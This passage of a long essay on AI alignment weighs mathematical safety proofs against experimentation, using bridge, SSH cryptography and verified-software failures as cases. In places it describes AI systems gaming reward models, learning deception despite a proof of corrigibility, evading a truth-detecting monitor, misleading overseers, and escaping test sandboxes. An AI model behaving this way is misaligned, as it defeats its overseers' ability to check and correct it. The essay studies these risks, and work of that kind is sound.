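Experiments also catch mistakes that are easy to miss on paper. A theorist might model training as a continuous decrease in the loss. For a network with one weight x and a loss of x², the continuous model always converges to the minimum, x = 0. Actual training moves in steps, replacing x with x − 2sx, where s is the step size. At s = 0.1, x shrinks by a fifth each step. At s = 1.1, it changes sign and grows by a fifth each step, so after ten steps it is about six times as far from the minimum as it was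 at the start. The proof about the continuous model is correct, but running the code briefly would show that it doesn't apply to training with the larger step size.

One sceptic therefore concluded that the most valuable thing alignment researchers can do is make repeated trials possible, perhaps by testing weaker systems earlier or keeping failures small enough to survive. On this view, someone who believes there will be only one chance should work on getting more. The success of language models was also good news, because their failures gave researchers a great deal of data without killing anyone.

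Theorists reply that some failures allow no second trial. If each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that nobody can recover from, the chance of getting through 20 generations is about 36%, however much people learn from smaller mistakes. Kosoy thinks nobody can extrapolate safely without a theory. She compares the problem to sending a spacecraft to Mars when engineers can test its modules only on Earth. Shah agrees that people need some way to extrapolate but doesn't think it has to be mathematical, since programmers often write new programs without proving anything about them. Kosoy answers that she could turn her reasoning about simple code into a proof if she had to, but that nobody can yet do this with informal arguments about AI.

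Shah also argued that a flawed method that is ready in time may be better than a perfect one that isn't. Suppose somebody tosses a coin 21 times out of sight, and you have to say whether there were more heads than tails. Machine A is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each toss. Machine B never errs, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. You would answer correctly about 97% of the time with A but only 75% of the time with B, since you would have to guess if B wasn't ready.

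A is attractive because its errors are small, independent and known in advance. Shah offered the example only to show that such cases can exist. Whether alignment is one of them depends on whether an informal method's errors are independent. They wouldn't be if an AI were looking for the cases its overseers get wrong.

Both sides would agree that iteration is clearly better wherever people can survive the failures, and the sceptics' advice to create more such situations is good even if the theorists are right. But iteration doesn't help with the first system that can prevent a second trial. People have to extrapolate to that system from weaker ones, and neither side has shown that its way of doing so is reliable.

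### What would change a sceptic's mind

Shah told Kosoy that he would be impressed by a mathematical definition of safety if he thought it captured the idea without shifting the difficulty to an undefined term. He would be equally impressed by a program that could take in any AI system and output "safe" or "unsafe", if he trusted its answers. The program could use any amount of computing power, so he was asking for the kind of unbounded analysis that theory-first researchers recommend.

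He didn't insist on a proof that such a system would perform well; realistic assumptions that captured safety would be enough. The program could also classify some safe systems as unsafe, as long as it wasn't too cautious to be useful.

They also found a narrower question that mathematics could settle. Kosoy hoped for a theorem that ordinary training of a neural network efficiently learns every function satisfying some simple, natural condition. Shah guessed that in any such theorem, either the condition would be false for most of the tasks on which networks succeed, or the number of training examples needed would grow exponentially with the size of the input. For a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, exponential growth could mean 2⁷⁸⁴ examples, a number with 237 digits. Kosoy agreed that exponential growth would count as failure, and welcomed the disagreement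 because a theorem could prove Shah wrong.

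## Where proofs have failed in engineering, cryptography and software

Shah and Kosoy were arguing about an imaginary bridge, but real bridges, encryption protocols and programs have failed after somebody calculated or proved that they were safe. Investigators often found exactly what the calculation or proof had left out. Some verified designs have held up well, and these cases matter just as much for deciding what a proof is worth.

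### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and fell into Puget Sound on 7 November. Its main span was 853 metres long but only 12 metres wide. An earlier plan had stiffened the deck with trusses 7.6 metres deep. Leon Moisseiff, one of the leading bridge designers of the time, replaced them with cheaper solid girders 2.4 metres deep. He relied on a theory of how a suspension bridge's cables and deck share a load, which implied that the heavy cables would take up much of the wind's sideways push and the deck could be slimmer.

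The calculation treated wind as a steady force, which grows with the square of the wind's speed. On the day of the collapse, the wind was blowing at about 68 km/h, so this force was less than a fifth of that from a 160 km/h gale. The deck rippled up and down, as it often had before, then began to twist about once every five seconds. It broke up within roughly an hour.

In 1941, the engineers Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff reported to the US government that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, and that oscillations driven by the wind had destroyed it.

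In the *American Journal of Physics* in 1991, Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan disputed many physics textbooks' explanation that the collapse was caused by resonance, with the wind pushing in time with the bridge's natural rhythm. At that wind speed, eddies would have come off the girders about once a second, far too fast to match the twisting. In their account, the twisting changed how air flowed around the deck, and the changed flow fed more energy into the twisting, a process engineers call *flutter*. For example, if friction takes 3% off the size of each swing and the wind adds 2%, the twisting dies away. If a stronger wind adds 5%, each swing is 2% larger than the last, and at 12 swings a minute the twisting grows about elevenfold in ten minutes.

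The Tacoma Narrows collapse complicates Kosoy's answer to Shah that the equation of motion will reveal resonance. A designer who checked for resonance would have found nothing wrong, because the wind shed one eddy a second while the deck twisted once every five seconds. To predict the flutter, the designer also needed a term in the equation for how the deck's motion changes the force of the wind. The theory already existed in another profession, since aircraft designers knew that wings could flutter.

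There were also plenty of warnings. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. The Tacoma deck moved so much that people nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie. Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington was testing a model of the bridge and had proposed changes only days before the bridge fell. Its replacement, opened in 1950, had trusses 10 metres deep. Engineers tested models of the new bridge in a wind tunnel, and such tests became standard for long bridges.

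Wind tunnel testing is a good remedy because it can reveal flutter to someone who has never heard of it. But engineers know how to scale the results from a model bridge to a real one, while AI researchers don't have a comparable rule for predicting from tests on a weaker system how a much more capable one will behave.

### A proof about SSH and the attack it didn't cover

SSH (Secure Shell) is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) showed that its encryption was insecure by the standards of theoretical cryptography. The paper proposed several small repairs and proved that the repaired versions kept messages private and detected tampering, even if an attacker could submit encrypted messages of their own.

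Seven years later, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson recovered parts of encrypted messages from OpenSSH, which with its derivatives made up more than 80% of SSH implementations. They also showed that the obvious way to implement one of the repaired versions would be vulnerable.

SSH sends data in packets, and each packet begins with a 32-bit number giving its length. SSH encrypts this number too, so that eavesdroppers can't easily tell where packets begin. The receiver therefore has to decrypt the length before it knows how much data to wait for. It can't check the authentication code, which reveals tampering, until the whole packet has arrived.

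The attack exploits this order of events. In the most common mode of encryption, the receiver works out each block of the message as

plaintext = previous encrypted block ⊕ F⁻¹(this encrypted block),

where F⁻¹ is the cipher's decryption step, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The attacker copies an encrypted block from earlier traffic and sends it as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts the block and takes its first 32 bits to be a length. The attacker then sends random blocks, one at a time, until the receiver reports that the authentication code is wrong. The number of blocks reveals the length.

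A four-bit example shows how this exposes the original message. Suppose the length is 1001 and the encrypted block immediately before the new packet was 0011. Then F⁻¹ of the copied block is 1001 ⊕ 0011 = 1010. If the encrypted block before the copied block in the original traffic was 0110, the original plaintext was 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100. The attacker could see both of these preceding encrypted blocks on the network and did not need to break the cipher.

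The real attack was less reliable, because OpenSSH rejected any length that was above 2¹⁸ bytes or did not give a whole number of cipher blocks. A copied block passes both checks about once in 262,000 attempts, and the attacker then learns 32 bits. But OpenSSH sent an error message when a packet failed the first check, and closed the connection without one when it failed the second. An attacker could therefore tell when a block had passed the first check, which happens about once in 16,000 attempts and reveals 14 bits. Each attempt ends the connection, but a program that keeps reconnecting and sending the same password gives the attacker many attempts. The SSH standard had recommended checking the length to protect servers from being overloaded, but the check also gave attackers a way to learn encrypted data.

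Albrecht and colleagues trace the problem to two omissions from the 2002 model. It didn't distinguish between the ways decryption can fail, and it didn't allow the amount of data the receiver waits for to depend on what it has just decrypted. Bellare and colleagues knew that decryption could fail at several points, but they hadn't included the differences in what the attacker could observe.

In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) say that the attacks "partially invalidate" the 2002 analysis. They built a model in which encrypted data can arrive in pieces, and proved that SSH is secure in this model if it uses counter mode. In counter mode, the decryption of a block depends on its position, so moving a block reveals nothing about what it originally contained. Counter mode was one of the repairs Bellare and colleagues had already studied. Someone choosing a repair in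 2002 would have found proofs for both counter mode and the version that later failed, and could not have told from the theorems which was safer.

*A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* shows that the earlier repairs were incomplete. Its scan found about 131,000 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack and another 20,000 vulnerable to a new attack that got around OpenSSH's first countermeasure. The paper also proves that some newer encryption modes are secure, using a corrected and extended model of data arriving in pieces and detailed descriptions of what OpenSSH's code does.

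### What security proofs are worth

The SSH repairs belong to a branch of cryptography called *provable security*. A cryptographer defines what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack, then proves that any successful attacker could also break a simpler component or solve a problem experts believe is hard. The result depends on that belief and on the definitions.

In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argued that provable-security theorems often have limited relevance to cryptography and lead to confusing and misleading papers. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) replied to an earlier version of their article. He said it felt ridiculous to answer such a claim and accused them of misunderstanding 25 years of research.

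They also disagreed about how often published proofs are wrong. Goldreich called such cases rare. In slides for his talk *CryptAttackTester* (2024), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein objects that Goldreich gave no figures or evidence, and notes that Koblitz and Menezes later surveyed many flawed proofs. Matthew Green argues for proofs in *In defense of Provable Security* (2013), but he too says that errors in them are common, and he hopes computers will help check them.

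Checking the SSH proof by computer would not have found the problem, because the proof defined the attacker too narrowly. Green discusses a similar case, in which some older protocols for agreeing on a secret key didn't state that each side must check that incoming values belong to the right mathematical group. A proof that assumes they do doesn't cover an attacker who sends a value from outside the group and learns something about the key from the reply.

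Green defends proofs mainly because they help people decide where to use the few experts available. Koblitz and Menezes have since made a similar concession, that proofs rule out some attacks and so let testers concentrate on the others and on the assumptions. They add that if a step is hard to prove, that may point to a real weakness. The history of SSH supports this modest defence more than it supports either side's stronger claims. The 2002 analysis exposed a real flaw and included a repair that lasted, but any readers who concluded that all the repaired versions were safe to use were wrong.

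### Dai and Christiano on what cryptography implies

Christiano compared his failure stories to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually turned those stories into definitions. Wei Dai, who had reported one of the early attacks on SSH's encryption, said the comparison made him much more pessimistic about alignment and asked why it didn't do the same for Christiano. In a separate discussion, another commenter noted that cryptographers needed decades to refine their definition of security, and that the earliest public-key systems in use all turned out to be breakable.

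Christiano wasn't sure why the two of them had reacted so differently. In his experience, theorists can easily describe ways to break a practical system, and such systems fail because nobody prioritizes security. He guessed that, for almost any system advertised as provably secure, a layperson with a background in theory could quickly describe attacks that the proof didn't exclude. He said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where an analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

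He suggested SSH as a test case, where someone could compare a published model of it with a modern implementation. The model might have no serious weakness, one that was already known, one that an interested layperson could find with moderate effort, or one that only an expert could find with a lot of effort. He expected a known weakness or, failing that, one a layperson could find. He also doubted that serious observers had ever expected security proofs to rule out every attack.

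The 2009 attack partly supports both of them. Bellare and colleagues already knew that decryption could fail in several ways, and OpenSSH's security advisory called the attack substantially similar to a known weakness, although the developers hadn't yet seen the technical details. This is roughly what Christiano predicted. But Albrecht and colleagues describe a consensus before their attack that SSH was a secure design, and cite the 2002 proof as support for its basic principles. It then took specialists to turn a suspicion about error messages into a way of recovering 32 bits of a message.

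Christiano is probably right that it is easy to list everything missing from a model. But the list will be long, and most of the items will be harmless. Dai has more reason to worry about the next step, which is to identify the dangerous items before an attacker does.

### Bugs in verified software

Software verification avoids one weakness of published security proofs, because a computer checks every step. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when some crash or messages go missing. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results.

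Eleven of the bugs were in unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other software. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools, one of which could report success after the underlying prover had crashed. None was in the verified protocols. One proof assumed that the network never delivers the same packet twice, but the unverified code sent packets in a way that allows this. If a packet with an instruction to add £10 to an account arrives twice, the account may gain £20 even though the verified code behaves exactly as proved.

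Fonseca and his colleagues knew what the proofs covered, so they then built testing tools that focused on these boundaries. The tools automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

The best evidence in favour of verification comes from a study of compilers, the programs that turn source code into processor instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and three colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, had bugs in its unverified parts, but its verified optimisations had none of the errors found in every other compiler. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in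 which they couldn't find wrong code, after about six years of processor time spent testing it.

Even CompCert had a gap in its model of the machine. For one type of processor, the model left out the lower limit of −32,768 on numbers in a 16-bit instruction field, and CompCert sometimes produced an instruction with −44,432 in that field. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so the error didn't result in a program that silently did the wrong thing.

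Both studies found that the verified parts worked and that the errors were at their interfaces with unverified components. A compiler has a small interface, since it reads one text and writes another. A distributed system has to deal with networks, disks and crashes, so its designers make many more assumptions about things they haven't verified. An AI that talks to people and uses the internet would require far more of these assumptions.

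### Programs, machines and the people who read proofs

Doubts about verifying programs are much older than these studies. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read the proof, simplify it and use it in their own work, and that nobody will do this for a long and tedious proof about a particular program. They also argued that no formal proof can show that a specification captures people's original, informal idea of what the program should do.

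*Breaking provably secure systems* (Lipton, 2010) describes a colleague of Lipton's who was trying to prove that an operating system leaked no information. The colleague had written a formula that was supposed to express this, but Lipton showed him that it was true of every function, so proving it would reveal nothing about the system. A proof checker would have accepted a proof of it, but a person who asked what the formula meant could see that it was useless.

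The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish properties of an algorithm or an abstract machine, but when a real computer runs the program, the result also depends on wires, chips and electricity, whose behavior people can learn only from experience. Verification of a physical system is therefore always conditional on assumptions about how the hardware behaves.

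Several computer scientists were furious. The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly that the gap between a mathematical model and the thing it describes exists throughout applied mathematics. If that gap made verification worthless, it would also make calculating the load on a bridge worthless. Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI framework, thinks the 1979 paper set computer science back by decades and encouraged the sloppy design behind today's insecure software.

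Proof checkers have largely resolved the complaint that nobody will read a long proof, and CompCert shows that such proofs can prevent real errors. But a checked proof can still rely on a wrong specification, and three of the bugs that Fonseca and his colleagues found were in specifications. Fetzer was right that every guarantee about a machine is conditional, but some conditions are more reliable than others. Engineers' models of a processor have been tested on billions of processors, while theorists' models of how training shapes an AI's goals have had far less testing.

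### A corrigible AI that wasn't

One alignment researcher imagined how the same problem might arise with a proof of AI safety. In this scenario, a team writes a complete definition of corrigibility, then uses new mathematics about differential equations to prove that its training process will produce a corrigible AI. An automated checker accepts the whole proof, but when the team runs the process, the AI kills everyone.

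In the story, training reaches a point where it could go either of two ways. The smooth path in the differential equations goes left, but one step of real training lands on the right. Suppose the AI has a single weight y and the loss is (y² − 1)²/4. The loss has two valleys where it falls to zero, at y = −1 and y = +1, and a ridge between them at y = 0. Starting from y = −2, the smooth path runs down to −1 and never crosses the ridge. Real training replaces y with y − s × y(y² − 1) at each step. If the step size s is 0.5, the first step goes from −2 to −2 + 0.5 × 6 = +1, the bottom of the other valley, and training stays there.

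If the AI at −1 is corrigible and the AI at +1 isn't, the team has a serious problem that it can't detect from the loss, which is zero in both valleys. Somebody will notice when a large step size makes training diverge, but in this case training appears to have worked perfectly.

Rounding can break the proof in a similar way. In one 16-bit number format that developers use for AI, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1 again. If training adds 0.001 to a weight of 1 a thousand times, the weight reaches 2 in the proof but stays at 1 in the machine. Developers know this and often keep a more precise copy of the weights, but a proof that uses exact numbers doesn't show that the copy is needed.

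In the story, a contractor also forgets a step that the proof depends on, which is to train the AI in mazes during epochs 500 to 550. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) The mazes remove deceptive behaviour at a particular stage of the AI's development. The contractor notices the mistake at epoch 729 and runs the mazes from epoch 730 to 780, but by then the AI has already learned to deceive and the mazes no longer help.

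The story was a warning to another researcher, who hoped to prove theorems about which training environments produce safe AI. That researcher replied that if reality violates a theorem's premises, the theorist has misused theorems by choosing premises that are too restrictive, and this is not a flaw in theorems. He wanted to start with simple results under weak assumptions, test them by experiment, and build on them only once they held up.

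Working this way would probably expose the problems with the step size and the rounding, since both would affect small experiments too. The contractor's mistake is harder to catch, because a premise that holds in every trial run can still fail in the final one. The team would need an auditor to check a record of what happened during training against the schedule in the proof.

### Shimi's list

It would help to know in advance what sort of assumption to look for. Adam Shimi listed six in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which he wrote while working at the AI safety company Conjecture. He thinks scientists and engineers make these assumptions so routinely that they forget them, and that alignment is unusual because all six may be false at once.

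| Assumption | Where it usually works | Why it may fail for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness: the forces involved have known limits | Designing a building for a range of temperatures and loads | Nobody knows a useful limit on how strongly an AI could act on the world |
| Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing itself | Studying fluids or chemicals | The systems of most concern don't exist yet |
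| Iteration: people can safely try again | Testing the Apollo rockets until parts stopped breaking | One failure might be catastrophic |
| Relaxed ergodicity: averages over what is possible now predict the future | Gas molecules in a box | An AI pursuing a goal makes improbable outcomes likely |
| Closedness: researchers can study the thing apart from its surroundings | Laboratory physics | An AI could use something that the model leaves out |
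| Newtonian behaviour: a push has a predictable effect | Mechanics | An AI may find another route to the same result |

Boundedness matters most for proofs. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker can do only a polynomial amount of computation, and most encryption in use would fail against an attacker without that limit. Shimi accepts three approaches: finding a solution that works without a bound, establishing a realistic bound, or forcing the system to stay within one. He objects when theorists assume a bound because it makes the proof work, and calls this "just a wish".

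Some proofs don't need a bound. Theorists of distributed computing prove that certain protocols never give inconsistent results, however long messages take to arrive. For AI, Shimi may be too pessimistic about finding bounds, since any particular system has limited computing power and access to a limited number of machines. But a safety proof usually needs a bound on what the AI can achieve, which isn't the same as a bound on its computing power.

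The failure of one assumption can also cause others to fail. If nobody can bound the damage from a first attempt, there may not be a second. Researchers then have to get the first attempt right, which means working on systems before anyone has direct access to them.

The closedness assumption failed with SSH, and computer security has many similar cases. Attackers have recovered secret keys by measuring how much power a processor uses, which isn't part of the cipher's mathematical description. In 2026, AI agents escaped test environments that their developers had assumed were isolated. Green describes in *New website* how security specialists blamed badly built sandboxes, while alignment researchers answered that no sandbox would hold a sufficiently intelligent agent.

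The list is useful for prompting questions. Someone who asked in 2002 whether the model of SSH was closed might have thought about error messages, but would still have had to work out what an attacker could learn from them.

### When the system looks for the gap

An explicit assumption gives testers something to check, and if it turns out to be false, people know which guarantee to withdraw. But people can't state an assumption they don't know they are making. If Moisseiff had written down that the force of the wind doesn't depend on how the deck moves, he would almost certainly have started to wonder whether it was true.

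*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* recommends that programmers prepare for this kind of mistake as well as block the attacks they can imagine. OpenSSH's first countermeasure targeted the 2009 attack, and a new attack got around it. Counter mode removed the relationship between a block's meaning in one place and its meaning in another, which protects against all attacks that use copied blocks this way, including ones nobody has thought of.

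The comparison with engineering is weakest here, because an AI, unlike a bridge, can search for and find the cases that its safety proof misses. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed because the wind happened to blow at a certain speed. If a proof fails in one situation in a billion, a machine that meets a thousand random situations a day will meet one where the proof fails about once in 2,700 years. An AI that compares ten billion plans will find about ten for which the proof fails, and if one of those scores best, the AI will choose it the first time.

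Alignment also differs from cryptography in a way that might make it easier. Cryptographers assume there will be attackers, whereas Christiano sees alignment as mainly about not creating an adversary, and isn't sure that the two problems behave alike. *AI safety mindset* agrees that the AI shouldn't be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls this a large "if". Making everything go right takes much the same scrutiny as computer security, because the designers have to ask whether the AI could get more of what it is optimising for in a way they didn't intend.

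This search can also begin before any AI wants to deceive. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity inside a network that reliably shows whether it represents a statement as true. They could use the pattern to monitor the network. If they instead train the network until everything it says matches the pattern, it may learn to tell the truth, or it may learn to represent the truth somewhere else. Training favours whatever scores well, so it can find a gap between the pattern and the truth without anyone looking for one.

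A mistake in a proof about training can be worse than a mistake in a proof about containment. The verifier on the water tank is meant to work even if the AI is hostile, so its designers have at least planned for an opponent. The team that proved its AI would be corrigible had no such plan, and when training converged to the wrong minimum, it produced the opponent that the proof had ruled out.

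## How much of a theorem survives when an assumption is false

That team's proof relied on assumptions that turned out to be false, but every useful theorem assumes something false. A false assumption matters when it changes the answer. A surveyor can treat a field as flat and still get its area nearly right, but anyone who plans drains on the same assumption will probably flood it. Economists have argued about unrealistic models for generations, and some have suggested ways to find the assumptions that matter.

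### Tests from economics and philosophy

In *Economics Rules* (2015), Dani Rodrik calls an assumption *critical* if making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion. An assumption can be critical for one question and harmless for another. Suppose smokers buy (10 − p) million packs of cigarettes a week at a price of p dollars. If competing firms supply (p − 2) million packs, the price settles at $6 and smokers buy 4 million. A monopolist who can make any number of packs for $2 each would also charge $6. A tax of $1 a pack raises the price to $6.50 in both markets, so an economist studying the tax can safely assume competition. But that assumption is critical if the government caps the price at $5. Competing firms would cut production to 3 million packs, while the monopolist would raise it to 5 million because selling fewer packs would no longer raise the price.

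By this test, the off-switch game's assumption that the human makes no mistakes is critical when the robot is nearly certain, because a human error rate of 2% can then remove the robot's reason to defer. The power-seeking theorems depend critically on the assumption that goals are chosen at random. Their assumption that agents are optimal turned out not to be critical, since Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorems to far less capable agents.

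Rodrik's test works only if somebody can redo the derivation with the better assumption. In *Chameleons* (2014), Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, proposes a simpler check. He wants people to compare a model's assumptions with what they already know about the world before they apply the model. He complains about economists who present a model's conclusion as policy advice, then reply that it was only a model when somebody questions the assumptions. Someone who can choose any assumptions can derive almost any conclusion, so a derivation alone is little evidence that the conclusion is true.

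The philosopher Nancy Cartwright explains why a rigorous derivation can't replace that check. Galileo used smooth ramps to reduce friction so that he could see what gravity does by itself, and gravity still pulls in the same way when friction returns. Economists often add assumptions to make the mathematics work, such as that everybody lives for exactly two periods. The conclusion may depend on these assumptions, and the proof shows only that it follows when all of them are true. Assuming unlimited computing power can look like reducing friction but turn out to be an assumption of the economists' kind, as it did in the 2018 debate theorem.

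### Gradual loss: agents that contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an AI can't become good at a wide range of tasks without learning how its surroundings work, at least in a simplified setting. The environment has finitely many states, and an agent can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and it never changes. A world model is a table of these probabilities. The agent sees the current state and doesn't act at random.

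The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal of depth up to n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. A goal is a list of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest list. The failure rate δ measures *regret*, the gap between what an agent achieves and what it could have achieved.

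The proof recovers the table from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent or asking it to predict anything. Suppose a robot's key turns a stiff lock with unknown probability P on each attempt. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet either by pressing a red button and then having the key turn at most k times in 100 attempts, or by pressing a blue button and then having it turn more than k times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely result. If it presses blue for low values of k and switches to red at about k = 30, P is about 0.3.

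If P̂ is the estimate, its error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate δ | Goals up to depth 101 | Goals up to depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.0065 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.0092 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.065 |

The bound loosens gradually as the agent's performance drops, and longer goals offset the loss. If an agent achieves goals of depth 10,001 at one hundredth of the best possible rate, the bound is as tight as it is for a perfect agent at depth 101.

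The guarantee disappears for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its behavior revealing anything about the size of a probability. For example, an optimal robot's choice between two locks shows which one is more likely to open, but not whether that lock opens 2% of the time or 98%. The bound is also weak for rare events, which are often what safety researchers care about most. If a key breaks once in 1,000 attempts, the estimate from a perfect agent at depth 101 could be off by 0.0045, more than four times the true probability.

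Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violate the competence assumption. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the theorem. So in this environment, the agents only had to perform well on average for the method to work. But the environment met all the theorem's other conditions, so the experiment didn't show which of those are critical.

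*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these assumptions. The first extension allows agents that act at random, but the proof then requires δ < 1/2. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between red and blue will meet the goal half the time, whatever the lock does. It is therefore always at least half as good as the best robot, yet its choices reveal nothing about the lock. With 100 attempts and P = 0.3, the bound on the error rises gradually over most of the range, from 0.07 at δ = 0 to 0.11 at 0.4, then reaches 0.16 at 0.49, and at 0.5 there is no bound.

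Cifuentes also proves that the theorem holds when the agent sees only part of the world, or even nothing, which he admits is counterintuitive. The proof relies on goals that have no time limit and that refer to the true state of the world, including parts the agent can't see. Without a time limit, a blindfolded robot can try actions at random until it happens to have used the key 100 times. It needs to know P only to choose a button at the start, and it may reach a goal without noticing. If the robot were penalized for taking longer, the theorem might be false. If the goals referred to what the robot observes, a robot that sees nothing could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world.

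Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. That would help with the hardest part of the guarantee view, but Pfleiderer's check raises two problems. Somebody would have to list the relevant states of the world before posing goals about them, and nobody can yet do this for biology or human behaviour. The agent would also have to try its best at every goal, and an agent trying to mislead its overseers could deliberately choose the wrong action. The theorem gives good reason to expect that capable agents have learned a lot about how the world works, but weaker reason to expect that people can extract that knowledge.

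### Sudden loss: catastrophic Goodhart

Developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's ratings, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. The reward model always contains errors, so they usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether this penalty is enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

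The penalty uses *KL divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

Here P(x) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the original gives it. D is zero if the two chatbots behave identically, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The chatbot is trained to maximise the average reward minus β × D, where β is the strength of the penalty.

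Let the reward be U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. For example, a distribution is heavy-tailed if that probability falls as 1/t³, while a normal distribution and one where the probability is e⁻ᵗ are both light-tailed.

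Suppose the trained chatbot gives answers with an error above t with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before. This cheating adds at least 10 to its average reward, since 10/t × t = 10. The KL divergence depends on how often the original chatbot gave such answers:

| Error level t | How often the chatbot cheats | KL if the original exceeded t with probability 1/t³ | KL if the original exceeded t with probability e⁻ᵗ |
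|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 answer in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the chatbot can make the penalty as small as it likes by cheating more rarely and more extremely. The same method works for an extra reward of 1,000 instead of 10. So for any β, some policy earns an enormous reward, incurs almost no penalty and gives its old answers nearly all the time. Its answers are on average no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With the light tail, cheating more extremely doesn't reduce the penalty.

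A light tail helps most if V and X are also *independent*, meaning that knowing an answer's true value doesn't help predict its error. If both follow bell curves with a variance of 1, the best policy raises the averages of V and X by 1/β each, so half of the extra reward is true value. Kwa and colleagues proved that under light tails and independence, with no upper limit on V, the true value grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

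That theorem can fail for the e⁻ᵗ tail, which it counts as light. In the table, 10 units of false reward require about 10 nats with this tail, so if β is below 1, the chatbot gains more reward than it loses to the penalty. It can then increase the error without limit, and there is no best policy for the theorem to describe. The last step of the printed proof also appears to assume the infinite limit that the proof is supposed to establish. The conclusion does hold if V and X both have tails as thin as a bell curve's.

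Independence is just as critical. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues let V follow a bell curve with variance 1. The error follows a wider one, with variance 4, when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero for every V. But large errors are much commoner than large true values, so if somebody keeps only answers that score above a very high threshold, nearly all of them will have a V of at most 1. (The paper puts the limit of their average value at 0. It appears to be 1, but either way the true value stops rising.)

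Kwa and colleagues then did roughly what Pfleiderer recommends and measured the tails of the scores from two publicly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

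Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so they also searched for strings that Starling would score highest. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama. The average reward would rise by only about 0.02, too little to make exploiting the string worthwhile.

This is decent evidence about two small reward models but weak evidence about later ones. A sample of 16,000 texts is too small to show what happens once in a billion, and the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Kwa and colleagues also measured the total reward, so they could only infer the tail of the error. Strictly, no such model's scores can be heavy-tailed, because it accepts finitely many inputs and so has a highest score. The practical question is whether a heavy-tailed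 curve describes the scores well up to very large values.

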